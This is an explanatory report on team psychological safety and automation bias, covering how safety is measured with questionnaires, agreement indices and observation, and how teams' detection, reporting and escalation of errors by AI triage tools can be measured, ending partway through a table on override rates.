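# Psychological safety in teams that work with automated systems: how it is measured and whether it improves error detection and escalation

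## What is psychological safety in a team, and why might it matter when machines do part of the work?

Team psychological safety is a shared belief among team members that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or questioning a decision. Management researchers have studied it mostly in ordinary work, where the errors people hesitate to mention are their own or a colleague's. The same hesitation could matter when an alarm, an autopilot or an AI assistant does part of the work, because these tools also make mistakes, and a person who spots one still has to tell someone.

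Most studies of psychological safety examine teams without considering their tools, while most experiments on automation examine people working alone.

### The definition and its roots

Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, defined psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". She studied 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer to learn why some sought feedback, discussed errors and experimented while others did not. She proposed that much depended on what members expected to happen to them if they did these things. Teams usually take this expectation for granted and may never have discussed it.

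The idea was by then more than thirty years old. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, trace it to Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis, who wrote in 1965 about "unfreezing", the loosening of old habits needed before an organization can change. Schein and Bennis thought that people loosen their habits only where they feel little threat, in a setting that "tolerates failure without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt".

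*Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work* (Kahn, 1990) applied the idea to everyday jobs. William Kahn studied counsellors at a summer camp and members of an architecture firm to learn when people put themselves fully into a role and when they hold back. One of the three conditions he identified was safety, which he defined as feeling able to show oneself "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career". The other two were finding the work meaningful and having the energy for it. In both places, people withdrew faster from conflict with those above them than from conflict with peers.

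Schein, Bennis and Kahn wrote about psychological safety as something an individual feels, while Edmondson defined it as a belief shared by the group. Frazier and colleagues treat these as complementary views of one concept, but the difference affects whom a researcher should question and how to combine the answers.

### Why speaking up is risky, and why the belief belongs to a team

In a conversation for the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, Edmondson described an interpersonal risk as "anything that might lead to others not thinking well of you". Her example was a worker who is unsure what to do but does not ask, because asking might make them look incompetent.

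Speaking up can also have material consequences. Edmondson pointed out that the people who witness an admission may also influence promotions, raises and project assignments. The speaker bears these consequences at once, while the benefit of speaking goes largely to the team or the customer and may come much later. Edmondson argued that a person worried about looking incompetent can easily discount how silence harms everyone else.

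Edmondson gave two reasons why members of a team would share this belief, even though some people are bolder than others. They have the same leader and resources, and they see the same events, such as what happened to the last person who admitted a mistake. They pay particular attention to how the leader reacts. In an earlier hospital study by Edmondson, a nurse on one team said of drug errors that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

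Temperament still affects how safe people feel. Frazier and colleagues cite research in which people with proactive personalities were less likely to see a situation as unsafe, even when there was reason to. One person's answer therefore depends on that person as well as on the team, and the belief can be attributed to the team only if its members roughly agree.

### What psychological safety is not

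Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety, and *Psychological Safety, Trust, and Learning in Organizations* (Edmondson, 2004) separates the two in three ways. Trust is a judgment about whether another person will act in my interests, while psychological safety is about whether others will give me the benefit of the doubt when I ask or admit something. Psychological safety also concerns a much shorter period than trust, the moments just after a particular remark. Finally, it describes a group, while trust mainly exists between two people. A junior technician can trust a senior engineer completely and still expect colleagues at the weekly meeting to laugh at a basic question.

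The distinction between psychological safety and trust is clearer in theory than in the first data. Edmondson acknowledged that the results of her 1999 study could not conclusively separate the two.

Cohesion is easier to distinguish from psychological safety, since disagreement may feel most disloyal in a close-knit group. Edmondson cited groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way such groups suppress doubts. If everyone on a team likes the colleague who chose the new software, that could keep them quiet about its faults.

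According to a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary of a later article by Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey, members of a psychologically safe team expect to hear hard truths and may find the debate uncomfortable. Leaders should consider everyone's input but need not agree with it, and they can still address a person's mistakes. Edmondson did not use the term to mean permissiveness or constant cheerfulness.

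A team can have high or low standards at any level of psychological safety, and more safety may not always help. *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins et al., 2022) analyzed more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers in 545 schools over three years. Psychological safety alone did not help schools' performance over time. The best combination was relatively low safety with relatively high felt accountability, which surprised the researchers. The study covered whole schools rather than teams catching errors, so it does not settle whether safety helps people report faults, but it counts against treating a high safety score as an end in itself.

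### How people go wrong with automated systems

An automated system is any tool that does part of a team's work or advises on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Examples include email spam filters and autopilots.

Automation bias is relying on an automated tool's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error that result. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a writer who stops proofreading because the spell-checker is on may miss "form" typed for "from". A commission error is following a wrong instruction from the tool although other information contradicts it, as when a driver obeys a navigation app and turns into a street with a visible "road closed"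 sign.

When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground (Lee and See). *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the UK Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People accepted the system's figures even though it was unlikely that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

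Skitka's laboratory work shows why organizations keep using aids that cause such errors. Eighty students each performed a simulated flying task, some with a monitoring aid that prompted them about events. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid failed to prompt them about an event, and they missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without the aid. On six others it recommended the wrong action, and they followed it 3.92 times on average, a mistake that students without the aid could not make. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84.

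The participants were students using a simple aid, decades before present AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

The remedy is calibrated reliance, which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. The driver with calibrated reliance follows the app around a traffic jam she cannot see and ignores it at the closed street. People who distrust a tool across the board can lose its benefits, as did the paper-mill operators Lee and See mention, who rejected automated controllers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct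 output alone. A count of how often a team challenges its tool is therefore ambiguous, since some of the challenges will be mistaken.

### From a tool's error to someone acting

For a team to correct a tool's mistake, someone has to notice it, someone has to speak up, the problem has to be recorded or escalated, and someone has to act, in that order. The process can fail at any of these steps.

One example is triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, reports that nurses identified patients needing critical care more accurately with a hospital's AI tool. But such tools still miss critical cases and raise false alarms. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies and projected, under stated assumptions, 12 to 38 fewer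 missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. A tool can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes an experiment on real emergency records in which adding one stigmatizing detail made AI models move some high-risk patients down the queue.

Suppose, then, that a man arrives with such a label in his record and the AI ranks him as able to wait.

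The triage nurse may see that the patient is sweating and short of breath, and think the system has ranked him too low. This counts as error detection whether or not she tells anyone. But if the waiting room is full and the screen shows a low priority, she may move on to the next patient without noticing the problem, which would be an omission error.

If she does notice, she has to voice her doubt to someone who can act on it, which carries interpersonal risk. She might be wrong, and she would be holding up a busy department to contradict a system that its managers chose. She would also have to interrupt a physician who outranks her, and Kahn saw people hold back in that situation. If hospital rules allow it, she could instead quietly move the man up the list herself. That would help him, but nobody else would learn that the tool had erred.

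Speaking up can lead to escalation and to error reporting. Escalation passes the current problem to someone with the authority or skill to intervene, such as the physician on duty, and it can help this man now. Error reporting records the wrong ranking afterwards, which may help the next patient with the same label. A department might be good at one and poor at the other.

Finally, the physician has to examine the man, and someone responsible for the tool has to look into the ranking. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, observe that detection is of limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. The likelihood that someone will act probably also affects the nurse's earlier decision. Edmondson reasoned that people reveal errors when they expect not to be rejected and believe that the team can do something useful with the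 information. She called the second belief team efficacy, but in her data it explained little once she had accounted for psychological safety.

Psychological safety is a belief about how others will react to what one says, so it most directly affects whether people speak up. It cannot improve the tool or give anyone the authority to switch it off. Liu and colleagues extend Edmondson's findings on furniture-company teams to AI, arguing that workers need to be able to challenge AI-supported decisions and need explicit protection when they slow the work. The extension is reasonable, but they do not test it.

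It is much less clear whether psychological safety also affects how well people notice errors. Skitka's students worked alone, with no colleagues to judge them, and still missed problems that the automated aid missed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, attributes complacency to attention. Experts and novices alike stop monitoring a tool closely when other tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not prevent this.

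On the other hand, people in a team sometimes notice errors together. The nurse may have only a slight doubt, and the error may be detected only because she asks a colleague to take a look. Someone who has learned that doubts are unwelcome might also, in time, stop looking for problems. Does psychological safety change what people notice, or only what they say once they have noticed it?

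## How is psychological safety measured?

Testing whether psychological safety improves error detection and escalation requires a measure of it that is separate from what people notice and report. Researchers nearly always use a questionnaire, most often the seven statements Edmondson wrote for the 1999 study of furniture-company teams, or an adaptation of them. Nearly all the evidence on how well these questionnaires work comes from ordinary teamwork. Two recent surveys have applied the idea to AI tools, but both have problems.

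### The seven-item scale

Edmondson observed eight team meetings at the company and interviewed 17 people before writing any survey statements. A member of one product team told her that people on other teams "stay silent" if they do not get their way. A member of a management team described colleagues trying to work out what the leader wanted to hear. Edmondson turned themes like these into seven statements, which each team member rates from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 7 ("very accurate"). NovoPsych's *Team Psychological Safety (TPS-7)*, a ready-to-use form, has the same statements and response options.

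| Item | Statement, in paraphrase | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teammates often hold a mistake against the person who made it | Reversed |
| 2 | Members can raise problems and difficult issues | As answered |
| 3 | People on the team sometimes reject others for being different | Reversed |
| 4 | Taking a risk on this team is safe | As answered |
| 5 | Asking teammates for help is difficult | Reversed |
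| 6 | Nobody on the team would deliberately undermine my work | As answered |
| 7 | Teammates value and use my particular skills | As answered |

Items 1, 3 and 5 describe an unsafe team, so agreeing with them has to lower the score. The scorer therefore subtracts each of these answers from 8. If a triage nurse answers 2, 6, 2, 5, 1, 6, 6, the answers become 6, 6, 6, 5, 7, 6, 6 after the reversal. The nurse's score is their average, which is 6.0 instead of the 4.0 it would be without the reversal.

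Edmondson mixed positively and negatively worded items to limit the effect of people who give the same answer to every question. Someone who answers 6 throughout scores about 4.3, near the middle of the scale.

The usual check on whether a set of items belongs together is Cronbach's alpha. It rises when people who score high on one item also score high on the others, and it rises with the number of items. In its standardized form,

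alpha = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items. Edmondson's appendix lists the correlations for all 21 pairs. They run from .28 to .56 and average .395, which gives 7 × .395 / (1 + 6 × .395) = .82, the alpha in the paper. Researchers commonly ask for at least .70.

Alpha cannot show what the items have in common. Seven questions about whether people like their teammates might score just as well.

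Edmondson's follow-up interviews help explain what a score means. The average across all 51 teams was 5.25. One publications team scored 3.9, and one of its members thought the leader did not want to know when things went badly. Two other teams with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9.

### From individual answers to a team score

Edmondson sent the questionnaire to 496 people, and 427 people from 51 teams answered. A team's score is the average of its members' scores. Any group has an average, so a researcher needs evidence that members of a team agree with each other and that scores differ between teams before treating the average as a belief the team shares.

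For agreement inside a single team, many researchers use an index called r_wg, which James, Demaree and Wolf proposed in 1984:

r_wg = 1 − (s² / σ²)

Here s² is the variance of the members' answers, and σ² is the variance expected if they answered at random, with every option equally likely. On a seven-point scale, σ² is (7² − 1) / 12 = 4. An r_wg of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than random answering produces. A common cut-off is .70.

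The intraclass correlation, or ICC, covers all the teams together. An analysis of variance produces two quantities. The mean square between teams (MSB) reflects how far team averages lie from the overall average, and the mean square within teams (MSW) reflects how far members lie from their own team's average. With k members per team,

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

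ICC(1) estimates how much of the variation in individual answers lies between teams. ICC(2) estimates how reliable the team averages are, and it grows with team size. Papers often report only the ratio F = MSB / MSW, but that is enough to recover both:

ICC(1) = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

ICC(2) = (F − 1) / F

If teams did not differ at all, F would be about 1 and both figures would be about zero.

Edmondson reports an F of 6.98 for psychological safety. With 427 respondents in 51 teams, or about 8.4 per team, ICC(1) is 5.98 / 14.38, or .42. The published figure is .39, which a team size of about 9.2 would produce. That is close to the teams' full size, since about 90 percent of members responded, so the published calculation may have used full team size instead of the number of respondents. The difference is too small to matter. ICC(2) works out to .86, so the team averages are reliable.

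The same questionnaire also measured internal motivation and job involvement, which are properties of individuals, and their ICCs were .03 and .04. The psychological safety scale had an ICC(1) of .39, so it measured something about teams that those two scales did not. But about 60 percent of the variation in psychological safety scores was between people on the same team, so teammates only partly shared the belief.

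Two invented triage teams of eight nurses show how an average can mislead. On the first team, six nurses score 5 and two score 6. On the second, six permanent nurses score 6, while two temporary nurses who mostly work nights score 3. Both teams average 5.25, the same as the average in Edmondson's study. If each nurse's score counts as a single answer, agreement measured by r_wg is .95 for the first team and .52 for the second. If one of the temporary nurses sees the AI tool rank a sick patient too low, the team's average is a poor guide to whether that nurse will tell anyone.

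A researcher who applied the .70 cut-off strictly might drop the second team, the kind in which a doubt is most likely to go unspoken. Reporting the spread of scores beside the average seems better. The cut-off is also easier to pass on questionnaires with more items, because the multi-item version of r_wg rises with the number of items. For example, if answers to each of seven items vary half as much as random answers would, the single-item index is .50 and the seven-item index is .88.

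The two kinds of statistic can also give different results. If everyone in a company felt equally safe, r_wg would be high because team members agreed, but the ICC would be near zero because the teams did not differ. Such a company would be a poor place to study the effects of psychological safety.

### Who rates the outcome

On the same questionnaire, members rated how often their team showed what Edmondson called learning behavior, such as reviewing its work processes, seeking information from customers and speaking up to test assumptions. Across the 51 teams, psychological safety correlated .80 with these ratings.

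She also surveyed two or three managers outside each team who received its work, and 135 of the 150 replied. The correlation between a team's psychological safety and these managers' ratings of its learning was .60. Safety scores account for about 36 percent of the differences between teams in learning (the square of the correlation) when outsiders rate it, compared with about 64 percent when members do. For team performance, the correlation was .72 with members' ratings and .47 with the managers'.

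Same-source bias, the inflation that occurs when one person answers both questionnaires, probably explains part of the gap. A member who is pleased with the team that week may rate everything a little higher, and one who has just described the team as open may want to give consistent answers afterward. The questionnaires also overlap; for example, a learning item about speaking up to test assumptions is close to the safety item on raising problems.

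The lower figure also has weaknesses. Edmondson pointed out that outside managers can judge a team's results better than behavior they may not see. Their ratings of learning correlated .81 with their ratings of performance, so both may reflect a general impression of the team. Such errors can lower a correlation. The link between psychological safety and learning behavior is probably real, since it also appears when outside managers rate the learning, but a study that relies on one questionnaire may overstate such a link considerably. Neither correlation shows whether psychological safety or learning behavior came first, because everyone answered at about the same time.

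Many researchers try to rule out same-source bias with Harman's test, which checks whether a single statistical factor accounts for most of the variation in survey answers. Edmondson's survey passed this test, but her correlations still fell sharply when she used outside raters, so passing is only weak evidence that same-source bias is absent.

### Other questionnaires, and watching teams instead

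Researchers have often shortened or reworded the scale. *Measuring psychological safety in healthcare teams* (O'Donovan, Van Dun and McAuliffe, 2020) compared six widely used questionnaires, the shortest with three items. For a study of neonatal intensive care, Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson used four items, about mistakes, raising problems, checking with colleagues and valuing each other's skills. James Detert and Ethan Burris used three items, all about what is safe "for me". This wording matters because an average of answers to "it is safe for me" describes how individuals feel, while an average of answers to "it is safe on this team" describes what they think of a shared setting.

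Shorter scales save time but lose either reliability or breadth. If the items correlate as they did in Edmondson's study, alpha falls from .82 with seven items to .72 with four and .66 with three. When a three-item scale has a very high alpha, its items are usually nearly the same question.

Hospitals also run much broader safety-culture surveys, which cover topics such as staffing and handovers and often include a few items on whether staff expect blame for errors. These items resemble item 1 of Edmondson's scale. They provide little information about whether someone can ask a basic question or contradict a senior colleague, so they measure only part of psychological safety.

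Staff at an acute hospital in Ireland told O'Donovan and colleagues about problems that suggested low psychological safety, but survey results did not show them. The researchers thought that staff might have misunderstood the questions, that the questions might not suit hospitals, or that only people who felt safe might have replied. This led them to ask 22 hospital staff to choose and amend items from the existing scales.

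The staff objected to the word "risk". In a hospital, "it is safe to take a risk" sounds like an invitation to endanger patients, so a careful nurse on a very open team might disagree with the statement. They also said that speaking up to a superior is harder than speaking up to a peer. The revised questionnaire has 19 items, with nine about the team leader, seven about peers and three about the team as a whole.

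The researchers tested the measure with 11 Irish and Dutch healthcare teams, 135 people in total. Despite what staff had said about superiors, scores for speaking to the leader were about as high as scores for speaking to peers, and in the first three Irish teams they were higher (6.7 against 6.3). People may really have felt that safe with their leaders. Or they may have been cautious about criticizing a leader in writing, in which case low psychological safety would have inflated their scores.

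The trial also showed a drawback of reverse-worded items. The only reversed item, on whether asking for help was difficult, was one of the three about the whole team. Alpha for those three was .38 in the first Irish group, .64 in the Dutch group and .50 in the second Irish group. Without the reversed item, it rose to .68, .79 and .90. People reading quickly can miss that an item is reversed. The researchers recommended rewording it positively, which makes the scale more consistent but removes the protection against people who agree with everything.

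Comparing scores across countries is even harder. On a seven-point scale, the second Irish group averaged 6.0 and the Dutch teams 5.4. The Dutch teams may have felt less safe, but they were also all nursing teams, while the Irish group included managers and therapists, and people in different countries may use the ends of a scale differently. Translators usually check for differences in meaning by back-translation, in which a second person translates the items back into the original language and the researchers compare the two versions. This catches wrong words, but it would not have caught the trouble with "risk", which arose among people reading the original English.

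#### Observation

The other half of O'Donovan and colleagues' instrument is a one-page form on which an observer tallies behavior during a team meeting. It lists 31 behaviors in seven groups:

- voice, such as asking questions or correcting others
- defensive voice, such as denying fault
- silence, such as a closed posture or a fearful expression
- supportive behavior, such as responding positively to someone's input
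- unsupportive behavior, such as interrupting
- learning behavior, such as acknowledging one's own mistake
- familiarity, such as laughing about a joke

The observer records leaders and members separately and notes whom each remark addresses. At the end, the observer adds up the behaviors that suggest high safety and those that suggest low safety.

Observation includes people who never return a questionnaire, does not depend on what staff are willing to write down, and can be repeated every month without tiring anyone. But O'Donovan and colleagues had not yet tested whether two observers of the same meeting would produce the same tally, or whether the tallies correlate with survey scores. They recommend reading the tallies alongside the scores without combining them into one number. A companion study, *Exploring psychological safety in healthcare teams to inform the development of interventions*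 (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020), added interviews to the observation and the survey.

Silence is the hardest behavior to observe, because a nurse who keeps a doubt about the AI's ranking to herself looks much like a nurse who has no doubt. A simulation can get around this, because the researchers planted the problem and know there was something to say. Using behavior to measure psychological safety can also be circular. If researchers count speaking up as a sign of psychological safety, they cannot then use the same count to show that psychological safety makes people speak up.

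Results are hard to compare because researchers use so many instruments. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026), a mapping of 112 studies, reports that researchers define and measure the concept in widely different ways, which leads to inconsistent findings. *The Presence and Potential Impact of Psychological Safety in the Healthcare Setting*, Psych Safety's summary of a 2021 evidence synthesis, describes the same problem in hospital research.

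### Questionnaires used in studies of AI

Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai hospitals that used the same AI tool. The tool recommended an urgency level, and the nurse made the final decision. To measure psychological safety, they adapted three items from Edmondson's scale and defined it as a nurse's perceived ability to use, question, override or report concerns about the tool's recommendations without fear of blame, punishment or a poor professional evaluation.

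They translated and back-translated the items, asked six experts to rate their relevance and clarity, and piloted the questionnaire with 18 nurses outside the main sample. Alpha for the three items was .92. By the formula above, that implies an average correlation between items of about .79, twice the figure for Edmondson's seven items. The nurses evidently gave nearly the same answer to all three items, so the scale is consistent but narrow.

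The definition also combines actions that may carry different risks. A nurse might feel safe following a tool her managers chose but much less safe overriding it. A single score cannot separate the two, and feeling safe to override the tool matters far more for catching its errors.

A more serious difficulty is that the scores show no sign of a shared belief. The researchers calculated the ICC with hospitals as the groups, and for psychological safety it was 0.000, so knowing which hospital a nurse worked at did not help predict her answer. Scores could still differ between shifts or smaller teams, since the researchers did not group nurses that way. They rightly describe the measure as an individual perception. It does not measure team psychological safety in Edmondson's sense.

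The concern about same-source bias applies fully here because each nurse supplied both measures that the researchers related, the safety score and the attitude to the tool. The survey passed Harman's test, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule the bias out.

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) measured psychological safety among 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, using 11 items that do not mention AI. Four items concern comfort with interpersonal risk, such as admitting an error or offering a half-formed idea. Three concern respect within the team, and four concern team learning. The researchers averaged the 11 items into one score per employee and did not combine the scores by team.

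The four learning items are the most problematic. Two of them, about taking time to improve the team's work processes and looking for hidden assumptions and counterarguments, closely resemble items that Edmondson used to measure learning behavior, which she treated as a result of psychological safety. In her analysis, the learning behavior items and the psychological safety items separated cleanly into two factors. An average over all 11 items therefore mixes the belief with its supposed effects, much as the observation form does. For example, an employee could score well because the team reviews its work diligently under a strict manager.

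None of the 11 items is reverse-worded, so an employee who agrees with everything gets a high score. The paper's methods section describes a seven-point response scale, but the note under the results table describes a five-point one. The average score of 3.91 would be close to "agree" on a five-point scale and just below neutral on a seven-point scale. Five points seems more likely, because 3.91 out of 7 would be very low compared with the averages from other studies. The paper reports its main finding, a link between psychological safety scores and adoption of AI tools, per one-point increase, so the size of the link is hard to interpret without knowing which scale was used.

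### Is questioning a tool the same as questioning a colleague?

A triage tool cannot embarrass, blame or punish anyone. If overriding it feels risky, the risk comes from people, such as the manager who bought it, the colleague who has already accepted its ranking, or whoever reviews the case if the patient deteriorates. On this view, the two kinds of safety are one belief applied to two situations. Edmondson's point that people watch how their leader reacts supports this view, because a leader who reacts badly to one kind of unwelcome news may react badly to another.

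A department could be a safe place to challenge colleagues but not automated systems, or the reverse. A junior nurse who would never correct a physician might readily complain about the software, because it cannot be offended. Staff might instead be more reluctant to challenge the software, because an override may leave a record that managers can check later, whereas a quiet word with a colleague usually does not. Which kind of safety a department has would depend on local rules as much as on the mood of the team.

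In the Shanghai study, Jiang and colleagues measured both psychological safety and perceived risk, meaning concern about clinical error, legal ambiguity and professional accountability when using the tool. Nurses who do not fear blame for questioning the tool should worry less about accountability, so higher scores on one scale should go with lower scores on the other. But a statistic that estimates the strength of the relationship, regardless of direction, was only .05. Perhaps nurses' fear of their own department is separate from their fear of the law, or one of the scales may not measure what its name suggests.

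Researchers could test whether safety with the tool is distinct from safety with colleagues by giving the same teams both sets of items and seeing whether the answers form one factor or two, as Edmondson did with safety and learning. They could then check whether team members agree on each, and which one better predicts whether a nurse overrides the tool or corrects a colleague. Neither AI survey allows this test, because the Shanghai questionnaire measured only safety with the tool and the consulting questionnaire measured only safety with colleagues.

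## How can error detection, reporting and escalation be measured?

Comparing teams' safety scores with the number of errors they report can be a misleading test of whether psychological safety matters, as Edmondson's first hospital study, published in 1996, shows. The study looked at people's mistakes in giving drugs, not errors by automated systems, but a count of AI errors has the same weakness.

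### Why better-led units had more errors

Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her study. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Each day they read charts and visited the units, and they also collected confidential written reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, physicians and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

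Detected errors ranged across units from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more detected errors (r = .74).

Edmondson's explanation was that the number of detected errors depends on people's willingness to report them as well as on how many they make. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake recalled feeling "like a two-year-old who had been bad" (Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*). Staff who expect that treatment have a reason not to report errors, and unreported errors make their unit look safer than it is.

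Other results fit this explanation. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight by how openly they discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the order of detected error rates, although one unit was clearly out of place. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error, which staff had no reason to hide, showed no link with leadership. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated .79 with coaching, while errors that investigators also found in charts correlated only .31. The relationship between leadership and detected errors became slightly stronger when Edmondson adjusted for severity of illness, so sicker patients in the better-led units do not appear to explain it.

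However, eight units is a very small sample. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of .74 runs from just above zero to about .95. The interval around .31 runs from about −.5 to .8, so the gap between voluntary reports and chart findings could be chance. The second researcher's ranking guards against bias in the survey but adds no units. The survey item closest to psychological safety, on whether a mistake "is held against you", had a correlation of .44 with detected errors, which was not statistically significant.

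The study gives a good reason to distrust raw error counts, but it does not reliably estimate how strongly leadership affects reporting. It also cannot show whether open units make fewer errors, because Edmondson could not count undetected errors.

### What a count of reports combines

Willingness to report matters only after someone has noticed an error. Edmondson's paper opens with a nurse who found a bag of lidocaine hanging where a heart patient should have had heparin. At least six professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription. For a team that works with an automated system, it helps to separate noticing from reporting:

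reports = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose three triage teams each receive 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 60 are wrong.

| Team | Wrong recommendations | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 (40%) | 6 (25% of those noticed) |
| B | 60 | 24 (40%) | 18 (75% of those noticed) |
| C | 60 | 15 (25%) | 12 (80% of those noticed) |

Teams A and B catch the tool's errors equally well, but B reports three times as many. Team C reports 12 errors, twice as many as A, but catches only 15, compared with A's 24. C's higher report count is not a sign of careful checking, because the team missed 45 bad recommendations and Team A missed 36.

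A researcher cannot tell from the number of reports alone which of these situations a team is in. Twelve reports could also come from a better tool that made only 20 errors, if the team noticed all of them and reported 60 percent. The researcher has to measure two of the three quantities on the right of the formula to work out the third.

The formula also assumes that every report concerns a real error. If a team mistakenly reported 2 percent of the 940 correct recommendations, it would file about 19 false reports, more than Team B's 18 genuine ones. The formula leaves out corrections that staff make without reporting the error. Team A's nurses may have fixed all 24 errors they noticed, while the tool's owners learned of only 6.

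### Measuring each step

The most direct way to measure error detection is to plant errors, because the researcher then knows how many there were to find. *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (Healthcare Innovation, 2026) reports on simulations in which physicians answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research center at the US hospital system MedStar Health, said that 75 percent of the physicians missed the error. Later sections describe experiments that planted automation failures in a similar way.

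Seeded errors can also help estimate the number of genuine errors. If a team catches 8 of 20 planted errors and finds 24 genuine ones over the same period, its detection rate is 40 percent and the estimated number of genuine errors is 24 / .40, or 60. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones. Twenty planted errors are also too few to compare teams, because the margin of error on that 40 percent is about 21 points either way, enough to hide the difference between Teams A and C. With 100 planted errors, the margin is about 10 points. People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual, and in live work someone has to remove any planted error before it reaches a patient.

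An audit of charts or system logs measures how many errors the tool made. A reviewer takes a random sample of the tool's outputs and judges each one, preferably without seeing what the staff did. Comparing the errors found with the incident reports shows how many went unreported. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites an estimate that, in ordinary hospital care, official reports omit over 95 percent of the adverse events documented in medical records.

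Audits are slow, and errors may be rare. If 6 percent of outputs are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain only about 12 errors. Researchers also cannot tell from logs or observation whether someone missed an error or had doubts and didn't voice them, so they have to ask, either in confidential interviews or straight after a simulation.

A near miss is an error that someone intercepts or corrects before it reaches the patient. Near-miss counts need a denominator, such as the number of recommendations the tool made. Twelve near misses in 1,000 recommendations is a higher rate than 20 in 4,000, which is only 5 per 1,000. Even a rate can be ambiguous. Rebecca Jones, who directs data science at Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority, which collects safety reports from the state's hospitals, says that more reports usually mean that staff recognize and report more events (Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca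 Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*). Dividing near misses by all known errors, including those that reached patients, is more informative because it gives the share of known errors that staff intercepted. Managers should be careful about rewarding staff for any of these figures. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report.

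Time to escalation is the interval between noticing a problem and telling someone who can act on it. The Patient Safety Authority (2025) describes a nurse whose pager had stopped relaying alarms from her patients' heart monitors. The pager was working when her shift began at 7 p.m. At about 10 p.m. she reported the fault to her unit director, then found that every other nurse's pager on the unit had also failed. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. Engineers had restored the alarms by 12:30 a.m. The fault may therefore have lasted up to three hours before anyone noticed it, and the repair took another two and a half, but neither delay measures how readily the nurse spoke up. A study that measures from the start of the fault will mix slow noticing with reluctance to speak.

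The average time to escalation is also misleading when it leaves out people who never escalate. Suppose ten nurses on each of two teams notice the same fault. On the first team, all ten escalate after six minutes. On the second, four escalate after three minutes and six say nothing. The second team has the faster average, but the share who escalated within ten minutes, 100 percent on the first team and 40 percent on the second, is a fairer measure.

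Researchers also need to know how many escalations were warranted, meaning that an independent reviewer agrees the concern deserved attention given what the person could see at the time. The reviewer should not know how the case turned out, because a bad outcome makes almost any warning look justified. A team can have a high share of warranted escalations because its members speak up only when they are certain, leaving many problems unreported. If one team escalates 10 cases, 9 of them warranted, and another escalates 40, 24 of them warranted, the first has the higher share, but the second has raised 15 more warranted concerns, along with 16 unnecessary interruptions compared with the first team's 1.

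### Why one override rate misleads

Overriding a tool is different from reporting its error, and measuring it well takes two rates:

- right outputs accepted ÷ all right outputs
- wrong outputs overridden ÷ all wrong outputs

A team with calibrated reliance scores high on both. Consider two more triage teams with the same 1,000 recommendations, 60 of them wrong.

| | Team D | Team E |
|---|---|---|
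| Wrong outputs overridden (of 60) | 48 (80%) | 6 (10%) |
| Right outputs accepted (of 940) | 888 (94%) | 846 (90%) |
| All outputs overridden (of 1,000) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

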